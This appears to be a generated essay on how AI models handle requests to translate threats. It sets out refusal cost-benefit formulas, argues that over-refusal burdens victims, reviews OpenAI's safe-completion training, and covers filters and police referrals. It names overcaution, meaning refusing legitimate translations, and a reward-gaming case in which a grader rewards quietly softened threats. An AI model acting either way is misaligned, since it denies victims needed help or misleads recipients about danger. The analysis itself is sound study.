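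*Omnilingual MT* reports that translation systems preserve toxicity, but this is only weak evidence that they don't soften abusive text. The tests covered 207 languages using a general collection of texts rather than a collection of abuse, and the method does not flag when toxicity falls.

All of this research is about insults, slurs and profanity. A calm threat contains none of them, so a model may be less likely to change it, and a competent translation would probably preserve the sentence about the daughter. The risk is greater for a furious message in which the swearing shows how angry the sender is. If a translation softens the swearing, the recipient could understand what he threatens to do but misjudge how likely he is to do it.

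### When refusing is worthwhile

A developer deciding whether a model should refuse a type of request can compare what refusals prevent with what they cost. Refusing is worthwhile when

p × H × u > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the chance that a request is abusive, H is the harm done if an abusive request succeeds, u is the share of that harm that a refusal prevents, and C is the average harm done by refusing someone with a legitimate request.

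Suppose an automatic judge has flagged 100 requests and a quarter are abusive, as in the earlier worked example, so p is 0.25. If senders can easily find another tool, a refusal might prevent only a tenth of the harm, which makes u 0.1. Refusing all 100 then prevents 25 × 0.1 × H, or 2.5H, and causes a loss of 75C from the 75 wrongful refusals. Refusing them is worthwhile only if H is more than 30 times C. If u is 0.5, H has to be more than 6 times C.

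The table gives the same threshold for other values of p. The 2% row matches the worked example's figure for unscreened requests.

| Chance of abuse (p) | H must exceed, if u = 0.1 | H must exceed, if u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 490 × C | 98 × C |
| 25% | 30 × C | 6 × C |
| 50% | 10 × C | 2 × C |
| 80% | 2.5 × C | 0.5 × C |

Whether 30 is a high bar depends on C. If a false refusal wastes five minutes of each legitimate user's time, 30 times C is two and a half hours. Most people would think that a small loss if it spared a mother a threat against her child, and the rule would favour refusing.

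But C is an average, and a rare, serious loss can dominate it. Suppose that 74 of the 75 legitimate users lose five minutes and the other never learns that someone has threatened her. If missing the warning is as bad as 1,000 five-minute delays, the average loss rises from one delay to about 14. With u at 0.1, H must now exceed about 430 delays instead of 30. If being frightened by a threat is as bad as 1,000 delays too, refusing these flagged requests is still worthwhile, but refusing unscreened ones isn't. If refusing 100 unscreened requests led to one missed warning, it would prevent at most 1,000 delays' worth of harm, even with u at 0.5, and cause 1,097.

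Nobody has measured any of these quantities for threats, so the rule can't settle the matter by itself, but it does show which disagreements matter. Two people who agree about how bad threats are can still reach opposite conclusions if one imagines a refusal that delays a novelist by five minutes and the other imagines a refusal that makes a mother give up.

### Other tools help honest users too

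OpenAI and others cite the availability of other translators as a reason to comply, because it makes refusals less effective. In the rule, this availability lowers u. But it also lowers C, because the mother can use the same free apps as the sender.

Suppose that a tenth of people sending threats give up after a refusal, that a tenth of legitimate users do too, and that switching to another tool takes almost no effort. Then u is 0.1, and C is a tenth of the harm of going without a translation. The two tenths cancel out, so when p is 0.25, refusing is worthwhile if a delivered threat does more than three times as much harm as going without a translation, however many other translators exist.

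It therefore matters whether legitimate users give up more easily than senders do, and there is reason to think some will. The mother may be frightened, or may think the refusal means she has done something wrong. A moderation system that translates posts automatically will not switch to another app unless somebody has programmed it to. A determined sender is unlikely to stop because of one refusal.

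Unlike a refusal, a softened translation gives the reader no sign that they should try another tool. Better translators therefore don't reduce the harm until somebody notices the error.

### Complicity

If other tools are so good that a refusal prevents no harm, u is zero and the rule never favours refusing, even when the sender has said he wants to terrify the mother. Many people would say that a translator should still refuse, because helping him would be wrong whatever he does next.

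The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point in 1973 with the example of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. George can take a job developing them, and if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will get it. If only consequences count, it seems he should accept, but Williams thought this left out something important about George's relationship to his own actions. OpenAI has a similar reason for refusing to calculate the volume of a bomb for someone with a declared plan.

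The rule can take account of this with another term, K, for the wrong of taking part:

p × (H × u + K) > (1 − p) × C

K does not shrink when other tools become available, but it does depend on knowledge of what the user intends, as the earlier comparison with human translators suggested. Complicity is therefore a strong reason to refuse when the user has revealed a plan to threaten or harass someone, but a weak one when the text is the only evidence.

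Developers can also easily overuse this reason. A company that refuses every request involving a threat avoids helping harassers, but the mother and the asylum lawyer bear the consequences. Newspapers are also more likely to report that a model translated a threat for a stalker than that it refused to translate one for his victim. This gives the company a commercial motive to give K more weight than it deserves.

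### Unequal burdens

Because C is an average, the rule treats 1,000 refusals spread over 1,000 people the same as 1,000 refusals concentrated in one small group. A stalking victim in C.W.'s position who needed translations could face hundreds of refusals, while a novelist might face one.

Refusals also do more harm to people with fewer alternatives. Someone who reads a widely spoken language can use several good free translators, but for Icelandic or Egyptian Arabic the conventional service in the WMT25 comparison was far worse than a leading AI model. If models also refuse some subjects more than others, as Im and colleagues found for nationality and religion, a refugee who needs a translation of threats that mention her religion may be both more likely to be refused and less able to get a good translation elsewhere.

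A developer could adjust the rule to give extra weight to losses suffered by people who are already badly off. If C counts double for recipients with no other translator, the harm prevented must be twice as large to justify refusing them. But a model usually can't tell who those people are, for the same reasons it can't tell who the senders are.

Ordinary bias audits are unlikely to reveal wrongful refusals. Most of the measures in *Refusal Is Not Scored* test for offensive content in a model's replies, and a refusal contains none. AI models used as judges identified the refusal itself as a harm in only about one case in 15. HurtLex, a dictionary of hurtful words, flagged every refusal, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is in the dictionary.

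As a result, an audit can lead to the opposite of the right conclusion. If a model refuses half of the requests that mention one religion and a tenth of those that mention another, its replies about the first will contain less offensive text, and the audit will show less bias against it. To find out whom wrongful refusals harm, a developer would have to count refusals and compare them by language, subject and the group the text concerns.

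## Responses between full compliance and refusal

A model asked to translate the sentence about the daughter into Spanish has options besides translating it without comment or refusing. The table shows what the four people in the running example would get from five of them, assuming the mother writes her request in Spanish and the others write in English.

| Response | Sender | Mother | Police interpreter | Novelist |
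|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate, and say it may be a threat | The Spanish text and a warning | The meaning and a warning | A translation with a note to remove | A translation |
| Translate, and add safety advice | The Spanish text | The meaning and some next steps | A translation with advice to remove | A translation |
| Explain it in the user's language | Nothing new | The gist | Nothing usable | Nothing usable |
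| Translate, but decline to sharpen it | The Spanish text only | Everything she needs | Everything needed | Perhaps not the version the scene needs |
| Translate, but decline to send it | The Spanish text, to send by hand | The meaning, but no help forwarding it | A translation to file by hand | A translation to email by hand |

### Translating with a note

The model can translate the sentence faithfully and add, outside the translation, that it may be read as a threat. "May" is important because the same words could come from a neighbour offering lifts home. If the user is that neighbour, the note could prevent a misunderstanding between the two families.

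The note does little to stop the sender, who can copy the Spanish text without it. It might make someone typing in a rage think again. It could also matter in an American court, where prosecutors must prove at least recklessness. If investigators obtained the conversation, a sender who had just read the warning would find it hard to deny knowing the risk.

Interpreters' codes forbid adding anything to a message, so the police interpreter would have to delete the note. Deleting one note takes a second, but in a batch of 2,000 messages some could be missed and end up in the evidence file. A police service should be able to turn the notes off.

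A longer note could advise a likely recipient to keep the message and contact the police or a support organisation. In the Zhou case, keeping the messages helped because detectives could compare them with his chats. If the user is not the recipient, they read a few irrelevant lines. The note is riskier for a woman whose abuser checks her phone, although the translation request itself would also expose her.

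ChatGPT shows local crisis resources to users at risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The post describes nothing similar for people who have received threats. Resources for them would need to be chosen with care for where they live, because a person who writes in Spanish may live in Madrid or Texas.

### Explaining the message without translating it

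The model could instead explain the message in the user's own language, without having to work out whether the user is the mother or the sender. The mother would learn that the writer claims to know which school her daughter attends and may be trying to frighten her, which is enough for her to decide what to do tomorrow. The sender, who wrote the message in English, would get an explanation in English and no translation to send.

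This depends on the language of the request, which is only weak evidence of who the user is. With a sentence this short, a Spanish explanation also contains nearly everything a translation would. An explanation is no use to the interpreter or the novelist, who both need the exact words. It is therefore a good replacement for a bare refusal, but not for a translation the model would otherwise give.

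### Declining to sharpen or personalise the message

A model can translate the sentence but decline to make it more frightening or to add the daughter's name and her route home. The mother and the interpreter still get everything they need. The sender also gets the Spanish text, but no help with rewording, which is probably the help from a general model that contributes most to abuse.

Novelists bear most of the cost. A model can still help them once they have described the book, though a sender could invent one.

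Edits that sharpen a threat are harder to identify. A sensible rule would allow changes that weaken the threat, such as removing everything but the complaint about the coaching, as the angry father asks. Calm wording can frighten more than insults do, so the model has to consider how the recipient would take the new version.

### Agents that can send messages

An AI agent can use other software for the user, such as email or messaging, so it can translate and send a message on a single instruction. With a chat model, the user has to copy the translation and send it, which leaves a moment to reconsider. By sending the message, the agent becomes what Goffman calls the animator, as well as the author of the Spanish wording, but the user is still responsible for the threat.

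OpenAI's transformation exception covers information but not actions, so an agent needs a separate justification for sending what it has translated. An agent may also have much better evidence than a chat model, because it has the recipient's address and may be able to read earlier messages. Those messages could help it recognize harassment that contains no threats. For example, a birthday greeting looks harmless to a model asked only to translate it, but an agent about to send it might see that the recipient's last message asked for no further contact.

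Checking whether a threatening message is going to the person it threatens is better than banning agents from sending any threatening text. A ban would be too broad, since the mother might ask her agent to forward the message to the police, and the novelist might want a chapter emailed to an editor. The check is easy with a police address but harder with an unfamiliar phone number.

Declining to send a single message barely inconveniences honest users or hinders harassers, since both can send it themselves. Declining matters more for a long series, because an agent could send a message every morning for months, which would remove the effort that otherwise limits harassment. Asking the user to approve each message would restore some of that effort.

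In some systems, one agent translates a message and another sends it. The translating agent may not know who will receive the text, and the sending agent may not know how the text was produced. A check just before sending is probably the most useful, because the wording and the address are final by then. There seems to be no published test of whether agents that translate a threat will also deliver it to its target.

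### What safe completion can do

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes safe completion, the method OpenAI used to train GPT-5. OpenAI's earlier training taught models to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of a request, whereas safe completion evaluates the reply.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example replies that another model wrote after consulting the relevant safety policy. These replies answer in full, give only general information, or refuse with a reason and some alternatives. In the second, the model writes its own replies, and automatic graders score each one from 0 to 1 for safety (s) and for helpfulness (h). The reward is

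r = h × s

A seriously unsafe reply scores zero, however helpful it is. A bare refusal scores low because it hardly helps. Indirect help counts, so a refusal scores higher if it includes an explanation and a useful suggestion.

Answering in less detail suits requests for information. If someone asks what methods car thieves use, for instance, OpenAI allows a broad overview of well-known ones. But a translation has no safe, less detailed version, because leaving out a detail, such as the school named in a threat, makes the translation wrong.

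The invented scores below show how the reward might work for the sentence about the daughter if the policy treated the Spanish version as somewhat unsafe.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful translation | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Explanation of the meaning | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Softened translation, grader notices | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Softened translation, grader doesn't notice | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

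A careless helpfulness grader would therefore train the model to soften threats. If the policy counted faithful translations of supplied text as safe, the first reply would score 1 and rank first. The formula doesn't determine whether such translations are safe, so whoever writes the policy has to decide.

It also cannot tell the four people apart when they send the same request without any context, but a stated plan to hurt someone still calls for a refusal.

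OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Compared with o3, an older model trained on refusals, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe replies 9 percentage points more often on dual-use prompts and 10 points more often on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained a pair that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

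| Model | Replies judged safe | Comparisons in which its reply was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In the matched pair, helpfulness improved most, while safety scored slightly lower under automatic grading on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

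OpenAI reports results for illicit behaviour, erotica, hate and sensitive information, but not separately for threats or translation. These results are good evidence that partial answers work for dangerous information, but they provide little evidence about faithful renderings of a threat.

Safe completion may help more with the wording of refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has a related aim, which is to keep the refusal but add an explanation and constructive alternatives. For the mother, the best alternative is to explain what the message means. For a sender who has revealed his plan, it might be to offer help writing something without the threat.

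### Filters, account review and bans

System-level enforcement can catch some of what a model lets through. OpenAI scans content and behaviour with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material, so it can catch copies but not a newly written threat.

A filter on the output can catch a threat that a filter on the request missed in the original language, but both would treat the mother and the sender alike. Filters therefore seem better suited to flagging conversations for review than to blocking translations.

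Trained reviewers at OpenAI read flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it, or ban the user, including from other accounts. The user can appeal. A reviewer who opened the mother's account might find weeks of incoming messages and immediately dismiss the flag. If a new account contained only one translated sentence, the reviewer would have no more information than the model had.

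OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be more cautious about sharing information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, and will be able to end conversations that fixate on violence. It isn't clear whether the first measure would affect translations, since they mostly give the sender no new information. The second could cut off a stalking victim who talks mostly about violence, unless the system can distinguish fear of violence from a wish to commit it.

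### Referral to the police

The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported in *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations in the Zhou case and passed them to human reviewers. Documents cited by Colton show that the local sheriff's office learned through the FBI in May 2026 that OpenAI had made an emergency disclosure. The messages covered about two months and described an escalating plan for a murder-suicide.

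The records held only Zhou's side of the conversations. According to Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats*, which quotes the Palm Beach Post, a deputy thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague outbursts. Zhou had also told ChatGPT that he was texting threats to his former girlfriend. She had blocked him, but he kept reaching her from temporary numbers.

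Zhou received eight years' probation, including two with a GPS ankle monitor, and may not possess weapons or contact the woman he threatened. The judge withheld a formal conviction and said he accepted the deal only because she had agreed to it. Zhou's lawyer said Zhou owned no guns and had been through a mental health episode, so nobody can know whether the referral, which came after she had been threatened, prevented a killing.

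The referral also depended on how much Zhou had disclosed. If he had only asked ChatGPT to translate his texts, reviewers would have seen threats without a plan, and might not have known whether he was writing or receiving them.

In an earlier case that ended much worse, OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 but decided against a referral. Police accuse Van Rootselaar of killing eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, about eight months later, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In a letter to the Canadian minister Evan Solomon, OpenAI said its reviewers had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" its threshold required.

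By April 2026, OpenAI's stated policy was to notify the police when conversations indicated an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The company says its criteria are flexible because a user may pose such a risk without naming a target, method or time. The same month, the Florida Attorney General's Office announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and subpoenaed its policies on users' threats to others (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The investigation gives OpenAI a reason to refer more cases to the police.

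OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, just over two a day. It has more than a billion users, so this is roughly one referral for every five million people. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Even if only one editing or translation request in a million were abusive, there would be about 380 abusive requests a day, and referral could deal with only a small fraction of them.

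The sentence about the daughter would probably not meet OpenAI's threshold by itself. The policy is also written for users who may be dangerous rather than those in danger, so the mother would have to call the police herself. Leaving that decision to her is probably right, since she may have good reasons to wait.

### The privacy objection

Many users reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it reviewed some conversations and might report them to the police, according to Al-Sibai, a writer at Futurism. A company has to scan many harmless conversations to find a few dangerous ones. heise online, in *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, asked OpenAI whether this meant scanning every chat.

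Scanning may also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts, including some who might have accepted help. Huxiu compares this with *Tarasoff*, a California case from the 1970s about a therapist's duty to protect someone a patient had threatened. It adds that American law lets companies volunteer user data in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard for doing so, so companies largely decide for themselves when the danger is serious enough. People who receive threats may become wary too, and the mother could reasonably hesitate to paste a threat into a system that might mistake it for hers.

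Deputies in Florida arrested a woman at her home in October 2026 after Anthropic reported a Claude conversation in which she allegedly threatened to attack a sheriff's office, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) notes that this account comes from an arrest report and that Anthropic had not confirmed the case. Its headline compares her use of Claude to keeping a diary. If that comparison is accurate, she may have made the threat only to the model, whereas Zhou was also threatening his victim directly.

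OpenAI says it limits who sees conversations and when they leave the company. Reviewers have restricted access and must keep what they read confidential, and most bans involve only OpenAI and the user. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* explains that the company does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. OpenAI gives governments data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

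These limits address the fear that OpenAI hands over conversations freely, and 200 referrals a quarter is few for a service of its size. People can still object to the scanning, which has to cover ordinary users to work at all. Appeals are also less useful after a referral than after a ban, because OpenAI can restore an account but can't undo a visit from armed officers to a novelist's house.

According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Outsiders could begin to judge the threshold for police referrals if the report included how many referrals led officers to a real danger and how many to the wrong person.
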